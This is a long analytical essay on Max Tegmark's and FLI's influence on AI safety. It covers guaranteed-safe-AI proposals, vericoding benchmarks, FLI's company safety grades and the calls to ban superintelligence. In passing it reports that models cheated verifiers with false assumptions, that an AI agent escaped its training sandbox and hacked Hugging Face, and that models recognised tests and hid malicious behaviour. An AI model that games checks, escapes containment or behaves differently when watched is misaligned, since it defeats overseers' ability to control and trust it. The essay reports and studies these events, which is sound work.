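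**The world model may be wrong.** Dickson argued that people will get guarantees, at best, about rough approximations of an AI's behavior over short periods. Dalrymple and his coauthors answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and that the verifier proves the AI safe for n steps within the model. The AI is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

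(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error of 1 in 10,000 per step, the formula gives about 90 percent after 1,000 steps and 37 percent after 10,000. The guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows, which supports Dickson's remark about short periods. The formula also requires a value for ε, which is hard to estimate for situations that have never happened.

Their other reply is that every safety plan depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then inspect and dispute those beliefs. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This is less convincing, because a verifier needs a model that covers every plan that could work, while an attacker needs an accurate model of only one.

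People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and his coauthors propose requiring the AI to be safe for every behavior in a wide set, rather than predicting what a person will do. But if the set is wide enough to include everyone, almost no AI can meet the requirement, because somebody could misuse nearly any answer. If it is narrower, the guarantee depends on whose behavior was left out. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, and how much economically valuable work would be left if people used such systems only for tasks they could verify.

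Physical machines differ from their models. Engineers used formal methods on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Dickson noted that this ruled out certain design errors in the computer but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

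*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more basic doubt from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term artificial general intelligence. He thought a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. Dalrymple and his coauthors have a good answer, which is that today's theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and the specification can require the AI to stay within those conditions. Verifying each hardware component, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, would also close some of the gaps that attackers have used. But Goertzel also suspected that the only AI anyone could prove safe this way would be an imaginary one that needed far too much computation to build, and better physics wouldn't solve that problem. Dalrymple and his coauthors concede that calculating from physical laws would take an immense amount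 of computation, and that even with perfect laws, no one could tell whether a molecule is toxic without detailed data about human cells.

Dickson also said that advocates were promising failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe correctly objected that the 2024 paper does not rely on such a promise, since the specification may contain probabilities. Dickson's description better fits the 2023 paper, in which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that their approach could "eliminate misuse" and that people could be sure their AI never lies or escapes.

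It is hard to prove that large neural networks are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed replacing the network with readable code, which would require people or AI to understand the network first. Recent work on verifying interpretability methods suggests that this is difficult. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences without changing their meaning to test the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that stand in for parts of five small open models.

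In one example, the most active items in the stand-in for a sentence about growing a dangerous microbe concerned pathogens. After a slight rewording, they concerned workplace culture, and an inspector relying on them would have let the request through. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the 20 most active items before and after overlapped by 13 to 54 percent, averaged over the layers. Part of this instability comes from the models themselves. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21 percent of cases.

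Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification to prove a limit on how far a stand-in could differ from the part of the model it replaces. By training the stand-in with verification in mind, they cut that limit by about 90 percent in one layer of GPT-2. They believe this is the first formal guarantee for this kind of interpretability. But they had to treat each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, even one as small as GPT-2.

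### Vericoding

Progress has been much faster on ordinary programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., September 2025) tested how well language models write code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The paper named this task vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and accepts whatever the AI writes. Tegmark was the last of the paper's 13 authors, eight of whom worked at the Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit.

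Bursuc and his coauthors collected 12,504 specifications in three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. About half were new, and they found that earlier collections of this kind had fewer than 1,000. Dafny and Verus, which works with the programming language Rust, do much of the proving automatically. In Lean, which mathematicians also use, the author has to supply more of the steps. The team gave each of nine models five attempts at most of the tasks, and returned the verifier's error messages after each failure.

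| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's summary uses the figures in the last column. They are a fair measure of what someone could do with access to all nine models, but they overstate how well any single model does. The same applies to the progress the paper reports on an older Dafny test, in which the program already exists and the AI adds only the hints the verifier needs. The success rate rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 96 percent, but the earlier figure is for one model and the later one combines several. The best single model reached 89 percent, which is still a large gain in little more than a year.

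The models usually had no trouble writing code but struggled with the proofs. Longer solutions failed more often. Most tasks had solutions of under 100 lines, while a web browser has millions.

Bursuc and his coauthors also had to keep the models from cheating. Dafny and Verus let a programmer write an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof, so an AI could assume something false and "prove" anything from it. Lean has a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. They rejected solutions that used such tricks and stopped the models from altering the specifications.

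Rejecting cheats doesn't fix a bad specification. When the researchers read a random sample of the successful solutions, they found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language. Some of the models had found trivial solutions, comparable to returning an empty list, which the verifier correctly accepted because they met the specification. This is the most useful finding for the safety argument, because writing a correct specification was a problem even for small programs with a known purpose. An AI that gets better at proofs doesn't remove that problem.

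Other researchers have used the benchmark and worked on the problem of weak specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, uses the vericoding benchmark as one of its two main tests. In the other, an AI must complete or repair proofs inside an existing software project, which is closer to what professional programmers do. *DafnyCert* (November 2026) is about certifying how strong a Dafny specification is, which would help catch problems like the empty list before anyone trusts the proof.

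### Supporters, skeptics and the companies

The guaranteed safe AI paper brought together people who rarely write papers with each other. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had both advised FLI on the pause letter. Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, who studies how people learn, had not been involved in Tegmark's campaigns in the same way. Clark Barrett of Stanford, Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley, Jeannette Wing of Columbia and Joseph Halpern of Cornell were among the established researchers in logic and verification. Some of them had worked on verifying AI for years, so they didn't get the idea from Tegmark. Their participation shows that specialists considered the program worth pursuing, even if they disagreed about how far it could go.

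The proposal also had government funding. The first author, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, led the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. Bengio joined as its scientific director in 2024. The programme drew on Dalrymple's earlier work, so Tegmark deserves at most a share of the credit for it.

Most of the skeptics knew formal methods well. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to think that anyone could specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. Another thought that most of the plan was too immature to matter if very capable AI arrives soon, but that AI could still make ordinary software much more secure. Defenders answered that nobody had promised major demonstrations by 2024, and that the projects under way would test the plan.

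Christian Szegedy, a coauthor of the 2024 paper, was then at Elon Musk's company xAI, but his coauthorship didn't commit the company to the proposal. The leading developers' main models are far larger than any neural network that Ladner and Althoff tested, so no company could use current verifiers to prove that such a model as a whole is safe. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that companies would want to replace these models with the collection of verified tools that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind, because it could not compete with a generally capable AI. He liked the idea of using AI to write verified software, as long as nobody mistook it for a substitute for AI safety research.

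## 2024–2026: grading AI companies and calling for a ban on superintelligence

While Tegmark and Omohundro were arguing that only proof could make advanced AI safe, FLI started grading AI companies on the ordinary precautions they take. It published the first edition of its AI Safety Index in late 2024 and three more by July 2026. In October 2025 it also called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

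### How the AI Safety Index works

The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

| Area | Indicators | What reviewers look at | Best grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, and outside checks on those tests | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- |
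| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules on which risks trigger which safeguards | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models, incidents and policy positions | B+ |

FLI staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own safety reports, research papers and policies, along with benchmark results and press investigations. They also emailed each company 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Seven reviewers then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, judging companies against fixed descriptions instead of ranking them. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI counted an A as 4 and an F as 0, averaged the reviewers' grades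 within each area, then averaged the six areas.

Five of the seven reviewers are AI researchers: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Yi Zeng and Sharon Li, who was program chair of a major machine learning conference in 2026. The other two are Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. FLI chose them, and Russell has worked with Tegmark since 2014, so they don't represent the field as a whole. But they don't simply repeat Tegmark's views. One reviewer rejected interpretability, the subject of much of his group's research, as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention".

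The companies' grades have changed less than their products have. The summer 2025 grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
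| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Small changes in this table mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28 in summer 2026, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F within a year, which probably reflects changes in the indicators and the panel as much as changes at DeepSeek. FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is more reliable because it is large and has lasted through the three most recent editions.

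Companies have also consistently received low marks for existential safety. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that every company had received a D or an F, and Tegmark said that reviewers found it "jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it. Seven months later, the reviewers still found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Those three scored above the others because of their research and support for outside researchers.

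### What the companies did about their grades

Five of eight companies answered FLI's questions for the winter 2025 edition. Five of nine did for summer 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. That is a respectable rate, given that FLI wants to stop much of what these companies are trying to do. xAI, which had answered before, didn't reply, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

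After Mistral came last, it told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit the way it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Tegmark replied that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey. Both may be right. Some indicators, such as preventing users from removing safeguards by further training, are much harder for an open model to satisfy. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had neither.

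A stronger objection is that FLI partly grades companies on how they respond to FLI. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company that sincerely opposes a ban can therefore lose marks for disagreeing. Reviewers choose their own weights, so the effect may be tiny, but FLI could remove the doubt by dropping the endorsement indicator.

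It is hard to find a change that a company made because of its grade. The survey did make some information public. OpenAI, for example, was the only company to explain how outside testing fits with its internal use of new models, and it disclosed that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Five companies also published or updated fuller safety frameworks before the summer 2026 edition, but FLI itself linked this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

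Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems neared dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These promises were the companies' closest commitments to FLI's 2023 letter. FLI had given these four companies the best grades in the table.

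### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023, the prohibition has no fixed end date, but it covers only AI that far surpasses people, so companies could keep improving ordinary products.

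The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Frank Wilczek, who had coauthored the 2014 article about AI with Tegmark. Hinton signed even though he had called the 2023 pause "utterly unrealistic". He had been warning about AI since leaving Google that year, so he may have changed his mind about what was worth asking for, but not about the danger. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, also signed, and he risked more than most because his employer was one of the companies trying to build superintelligence.

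Many of the other signatories came from outside science, including the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry and the rapper will.i.am.

A poll released with the statement found that 64 percent of Americans agreed that superintelligence "shouldn't be developed until it's provably safe and controllable". Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The first answer is easy to choose because the question didn't mention a tradeoff, such as slower medical research or falling behind China. Including one would have made the result more informative, but the poll is still good evidence that few Americans want to develop superintelligence as fast as the industry does.

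Tegmark has also urged companies to estimate the probability that they would lose control of such a system before they build it.

### The objections to a ban

Superintelligence is a vague thing to prohibit. If a law defined it as AI that beats all humans at essentially all mental tasks, a developer couldn't know before training whether a model would qualify, and a model that beat every biologist at designing viruses would be legal if it was worse than humans at many other tasks. Supporters can fairly answer that legislators often set a broad goal and leave regulators to define thresholds, but regulators would still have to find a threshold they could measure before the dangerous system exists.

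Enforcement is another problem, as it was in 2023. An American ban wouldn't bind Chinese companies, and opponents of any slowdown argue that the United States can't let China develop superintelligence first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup, told Common Dreams that China is worried about the risk too and that it is too early to give up on an international agreement. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would at least make a ban enforceable in the United States. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency.

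The hardest objection concerns the standard of evidence. Scientists disagree deeply about AI risk, so a worried minority could deny indefinitely that a consensus existed. Companies would also have to show that a machine was safe before anyone had built one. Russell answered that the statement was hardly a ban in the usual sense, because it only required adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers thought might cause human extinction. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, published by Swissinfo as *En EEUU, la inteligencia artificial está menos regulada que un bocadillo*, Tegmark repeated his comparison with drug approval and complained that the United States regulates AI less than sandwiches.

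The comparison with drugs supports putting the burden of proof on the developer. It works less well for a ban on development, because drug companies can make a new drug and test it on a few volunteers before applying for approval. If losing control of a superintelligence couldn't be undone, a small trial would be no safer than a large one, and the evidence would have to come from weaker systems or mathematical proof. FLI's statement requires consensus, a weaker standard than proof, although the poll question used the word "provably".

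Some critics think the whole debate is misdirected. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November 2026 that there is no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the danger comes from the people who control the technology. On that view, a ban would be harmless at best, and at worst a distraction from surveillance and automated warfare.

### From researchers to the public

In March 2026 FLI organized the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose backers describe it as cross-partisan. Its five principles are keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power, protecting the human experience, preserving people's agency and liberty, and holding AI companies responsible. The backers want a prohibition on superintelligence until someone has shown it to be safe, mandatory testing before companies release AI products to consumers, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause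 catastrophes.

The organizations behind the declaration included the left-wing Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the American Federation of Teachers, a large union. Individual signatories included Ralph Nader on the left, Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck on the right, and Bengio. By September 2026 more than a million people had reportedly signed.

The new declaration drew a very different crowd from the AI researchers, investors and philosophers Tegmark gathered in Puerto Rico in 2015, at a meeting he closed to journalists. Even if all 1,797 AI and robotics researchers who signed the Asilomar principles had signed the declaration, they would make up less than 0.2 percent of a million signatures. In 2026, FLI held a conference in New Orleans that brought faith leaders and policymakers together with technologists.

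FLI's other activities follow the same pattern. In March 2026, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. FLI has also published a Protestant view of AI, and after the November elections it issued a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning". The guests on the five podcast episodes it released from 6 October to 13 November were a filmmaker, the journalist Garrison Lovely, the sociologist Sherry Turkle, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Tegmark, who was the only machine learning researcher among them.

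FLI still works with researchers, however. They grade the index, and Bengio signed the 2023 letter, the superintelligence statement and the declaration. FLI had also campaigned publicly before, releasing *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons, in 2017. The balance has clearly shifted toward public campaigning, though, and Tegmark's account of 2023 suggests why. If executives privately want to slow down but can't do so alone, persuading more of their researchers doesn't solve the problem. Only governments can make all the companies stop at once, and governments respond to voters, churches and unions. A million signatures are therefore almost irrelevant to the question of Tegmark's influence on machine learning.

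### The companies' own calls to slow down

In 2026 some of the people building the most advanced AI asked for limits too. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, drew 1,134 signatures in July from employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. On 31 August Anthropic reported in a post on its alignment and security work that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

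OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment where it was being trained. Then, on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future.

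FLI organized none of these steps, although it could have written that sentence. The wording and stated reasons point to other sources. Amodei's title and Altman's reply, that "we need to pace the frontier", echo the employees' letter. OpenAI said it had paused because of its own agent. Constantin traces the November proposal to Altman's speech to the UN Security Council in September and to the July letter, and credits the suggested measure to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nine years before the essay, Amodei had attended FLI's Asilomar meeting and signed its principles, one of which warned against racing at the expense of safety. This shows that he had encountered Tegmark's ideas, but not that they caused the essay. Making a similar demand years after FLI did is not evidence of its influence, especially when the companies had new and alarming reasons of their own.

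The demands also differ in substance. In July, before Amodei's essay, FLI complained in the index that the companies supported a pause only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Nobody had defined what would trigger a pause or end it.

OpenAI's November proposal suggests measuring models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This helps somewhat to define the vague word "superintelligence", though predicting text well is only a rough sign of how dangerous a model is. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

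FLI wants governments to settle those questions by law. In September, when world leaders and AI executives discussed the subject at the United Nations, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) called their appeals for pacing "welcome" but asked for practical measures. He wanted companies to need a license before developing a system and again before releasing it. He also wanted criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Countries, he argued, should exclude companies that don't comply from their markets.

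### Tegmark's position at the end of 2026

Anthony Aguirre made that statement as FLI's "President and CEO". Journalists still often call Tegmark the president, as Fortune did in December 2025 and AFP in July 2026, though Axios called him FLI's chair that month. Aguirre now runs FLI, according to its own page, which is a better source for its job titles than press reports. Tegmark appears to chair it while remaining its best-known spokesman.

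In October 2026 Tegmark debated Oren Etzioni, who had signed FLI's 2015 letter while complaining about one-sided coverage of AI risk. Etzioni (2026) writes in *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark* that they agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. They disagreed about whether that summer's breakout at OpenAI, in which AI agents being tested hacked the AI company Hugging Face, was a case of rogue AI or human error.

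Tegmark went further in an interview with the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera at the end of that month. According to Newsbomb's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου*, a Greek report on the interview, he said that AI is already out of control. He compared the industry to a Greek tragedy. Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all understand the danger, he said, but none of them trusts the others enough to stop, so the rest of the world has to step in.

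Tegmark seems to mean two things by "out of control". The first is that AI agents can break out of a test and escape the control of the people running it, at least for a while. The OpenAI incident supports this claim. The second is that companies can't leave the race they are in, which would be a problem even if every AI system obeyed its instructions. The outside intervention he proposes is aimed mainly at the race.

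Tegmark also praised the Pope for calling for ethical and legal limits on AI, and predicted that such moral leadership would bring enormous change. He does not oppose all AI, and said at Davos that it could bring science's next great revolution, larger than Einstein's, and help cure cancer and end poverty if people build tools they can control. On 13 November he discussed the summer's events again on FLI's podcast, in an episode called *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*.

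## 2015–2026: students, citations and surveys as evidence of influence

By 2026, four young researchers who had written papers with Tegmark had moved to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, two of the companies he wants governments to restrain. All four went to work on understanding AI models or keeping them safe. Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni had been his students. Wes Gurnee and Samuel Marks had trained under other people, so he deserves less credit for their careers.

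| Researcher | Teachers | Main work with Tegmark | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziming Liu | Tegmark (doctorate) | Grokking, scaling laws, KANs | Assistant professor at Tsinghua University |
| Eric Michaud | Tegmark (doctorate) | Grokking, scaling laws | Resident at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2025 |
| Joshua Engels | Tegmark (doctoral student) | Weekday circles, test of autoencoders | Safety research at Google DeepMind |
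| Subhash Kantamneni | Tegmark (master's) | Number helix, test of autoencoders | Anthropic |
| Wes Gurnee | Dimitris Bertsimas, Neel Nanda | Maps of space and time | Interpretability at Anthropic |
| Samuel Marks | Mathematicians at Harvard, David Bau | Truth directions | Safety research at Anthropic |

### Tegmark's students

Tegmark's MIT group calls itself the Tegmark AI Safety Group, and on its website it appeals to people who are "concerned about humanity losing control" of AI. Students presumably know the group's focus when they join, so it is hard to say whether he changed their minds or gave them a place to work on a concern they already had.

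Michaud was interested in safety before he worked with Tegmark. He writes on his website that he worked on it as an undergraduate with Adam Gleave at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded. In 2020, the two wrote a paper with Russell on how to inspect a learned reward function, the score that a system tries to maximize. Michaud then spent four years at MIT. He also contributed to the 2023 survey led by Stephen Casper, the FLI fellow.

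Engels is the clearest example of a student who took the group's work into a company. According to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, he is a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, where he stress-tests models and studies post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. While at MIT, he had already written the critical test of sparse autoencoders with two DeepMind researchers, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan. In 2026 he was first author on a paper with the company's interpretability team, and both men were among its 14 authors. Tegmark's group gave him training and a subject that DeepMind cared about, and the collaboration probably helped him get the job.

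Kantamneni's early research owes the most to Tegmark, who co-wrote four of the five papers listed in ML Anthology's *Kantamneni, Subhash*. According to Singapore Conference on AI's *Subhash KANTAMNENI*, Kantamneni was a master's student in April 2025 and had been offered a doctoral place at Berkeley. By July 2026 he was publishing from Anthropic.

Liu took a different part of Tegmark's program with him to Tsinghua University. His faculty page there divides his research into using science to design AI, using science to understand AI, and using AI to do science. He still works on grokking and scaling laws and plans to study large models, but he doesn't list safety as an aim. As a professor he will train his own students, who may spread the physicist's approach to neural networks further than any paper does.

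Tegmark's earlier collaborators mostly went into fields other than AI safety. Tailin Wu, who worked on the simulated bouncing ball, became a professor at Westlake University in Hangzhou and applies machine learning to scientific simulation. David Rolnick, the mathematician from the 2016 paper on small networks, teaches at McGill University and cofounded Climate Change AI, which applies machine learning to climate problems. AI companies employed very few safety researchers when those two finished their doctorates, so the job market may have influenced the later students' careers as much as Tegmark's own turn toward safety did.

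### Coauthors with other teachers

Gurnee earned his doctorate at MIT, but the record of his thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience*, names Dimitris Bertsimas, an operations researcher, as his adviser. He had also spent part of the winter of 2022–23 in MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, in his case Nanda. There, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of a model's neurons, and lowered the limit until some probes relied on a single one. This let them find individual neurons that responded to a particular feature of a text. Gurnee and Tegmark later looked for single neurons that tracked places and dates. Gurnee therefore brought his main tool to the collaboration, and Tegmark probably contributed more to the choice of question.

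Marks had a doctorate in mathematics from Harvard and was working with David Bau at Northeastern when he and Tegmark wrote about truth directions. He later joined Anthropic, where he was the first author of a 2025 study in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals, did not. The study resembles the earlier work of looking for truth in a model's activations, but is much closer to a practical safety test.

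Tegmark has also trained few people by the standards of the field. MATS's *Neel Nanda* credits Nanda with about 50 alumni. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a fellow spends months with a mentor and a doctoral student spends years. But they show that a talented student who wanted to enter interpretability in 2023 had routes other than Tegmark's group, two of which Gurnee used.

### Gurnee's paper of July 2026

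Gurnee's best-known work since MIT is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A slide summary by Liang (2026) lists 16 authors, all at Anthropic, with Gurnee first and Kantamneni included, but not Tegmark.

They started from a theory in neuroscience that the brain does most of its work unconsciously and posts a few items to a shared "workspace", where many processes can use them. They looked for something similar in language models by searching for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation at one point in a text would alter the model's final layer there and at every later point. They averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

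J = average of ∂(final activation at t′) / ∂(activation at t), for t′ ≥ t.

If raising an activation by 1 raises a final value by 2 in one prompt and 4 in another, J records the average, 3. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's last step gives a list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted, while the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

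When Gurnee and his coauthors suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests the lens picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognized the test. Removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behavior that the model had not shown before. The researchers call the lens an imperfect tool. One limit is that it finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word piece in the model's vocabulary.

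Like Gurnee's work with Tegmark, the paper reads something out of the activations and then changes it to see whether the model was using it, but Nanda and many others work this way too. Gurnee's probes with Tegmark also needed labeled examples, such as the true latitude of each city, while the lens needs none. The lens refines an older technique called the logit lens, which came from outside Tegmark's group. Tegmark can claim to have helped train two of the paper's 16 authors, one of them as a coauthor rather than a teacher, and nothing in the paper suggests that he influenced it more than that.

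### Nineteen conference papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at three annual conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whose reviewers reject most submissions. ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max* lists 37 publications, including 19 papers from the main sessions of these conferences. Three date from 2017 to 2020, seven from 2022 to 2024, and nine from 2025. Another 13 are workshop papers, which face lighter review. The list omits the paper on truth directions, which appeared at a newer conference on language models.

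The nineteen papers show that the field accepts Tegmark's group as competent. Some earned further recognition. NeurIPS organizers chose the first grokking paper for a talk, as they do with only a small share of accepted papers. But the largest laboratories publish more than nineteen such papers in a single year. Fourteen of the nineteen have Liu, Michaud or Engels as a coauthor. All three have now left MIT, so the next few years will show how much of the group's success depended on them.

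Tegmark's papers closest to mainstream machine learning are not about safety. *Poisson Flow Generative Models* (2022), which he and Liu wrote with the MIT machine learning researchers Yilun Xu and Tommi Jaakkola, presents a way of generating images that treats each training image as an electric charge. Far from the charges, the field lines spread out evenly, so a computer can pick a random distant point and follow its line back to a new image that resembles the training ones. A 2023 sequel showed that diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, are a limiting case of the same method. Researchers could use this work without caring about Tegmark's reasons for entering the field.

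### What citations count, and what they miss

Comparisons with rival papers mostly favor the rivals, including on grokking, where Nanda's paper is better known. Khan and colleagues mention the number helix only briefly and reserve the word "landmark" for a 2023 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who traced the 26 parts of GPT-2 that work out who receives something in a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". Wang's team was among the first to identify a complete mechanism in a real model, and many later methods have been tested on it.

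KANs are the only work from Tegmark's group with their own section in Barez and colleagues' survey of the field. The Jacobian lens also has a section, just four months after Gurnee and his coauthors published it.

Citations and survey headings are evidence of attention, which can include disagreement. Yu's team cited KANs, and Gupta's team cited the weekday circle, to dispute the claims made for them, yet both citations count toward the totals just as endorsements would. Fashion can also raise the totals, as the rush of KAN variants showed. Citation counts can also miss influence, since someone who subtracts average activations to find a direction may well cite nobody because the method is so simple.

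The growth of the field also raises everyone's citation counts. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) found 4 publications on interpretable machine learning in the Web of Science database for 2014 and 960 for 2024. A good paper from 2023 therefore has far more potential citers than an equally good one from 2015. They found only 23 publications in 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability" and machine learning, partly because researchers in that area publish so much on blogs and forums, which such databases don't cover. Citation counts for Tegmark's interpretability papers are thus inflated by the field's growth and reduced by these gaps in coverage, but the relative size of the two effects is unknown.

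Invitations from peers may be a better guide to his standing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the field should do next. Tegmark and Michaud were among its 29 authors, who came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Tegmark also sat on the 14-member steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. He is clearly an insider within AI safety. But Bengio and Russell have been his allies for years, so his place on the committee is weak evidence of his standing in the rest of machine learning.

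### What researchers told AI Impacts

The best evidence about the rest of the field comes from AI Impacts, a small research group that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main conferences. FLI gave it a modest grant in 2015. Its surveys include a question on whether society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now.

| Survey | People surveyed | Responses | Response rate | Want more priority for safety |
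|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 48% |
| 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

AI Impacts ran its second survey in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and FLI published its pause letter in March 2023. Neither event can explain the rise from 48 to 69 percent, and neither seems to have raised the figure further by the autumn of 2023. A fourth survey, from December 2024, came out in September 2026, but the largest change on this question had happened by the second.

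The question is relative to current levels, which complicates comparisons between years. Companies spent much more on safety in 2023 than in 2016, so a researcher who answered "more" in both years wanted a higher level the second time. Concern could therefore have risen from 2022 to 2023 even if the answers did not change.

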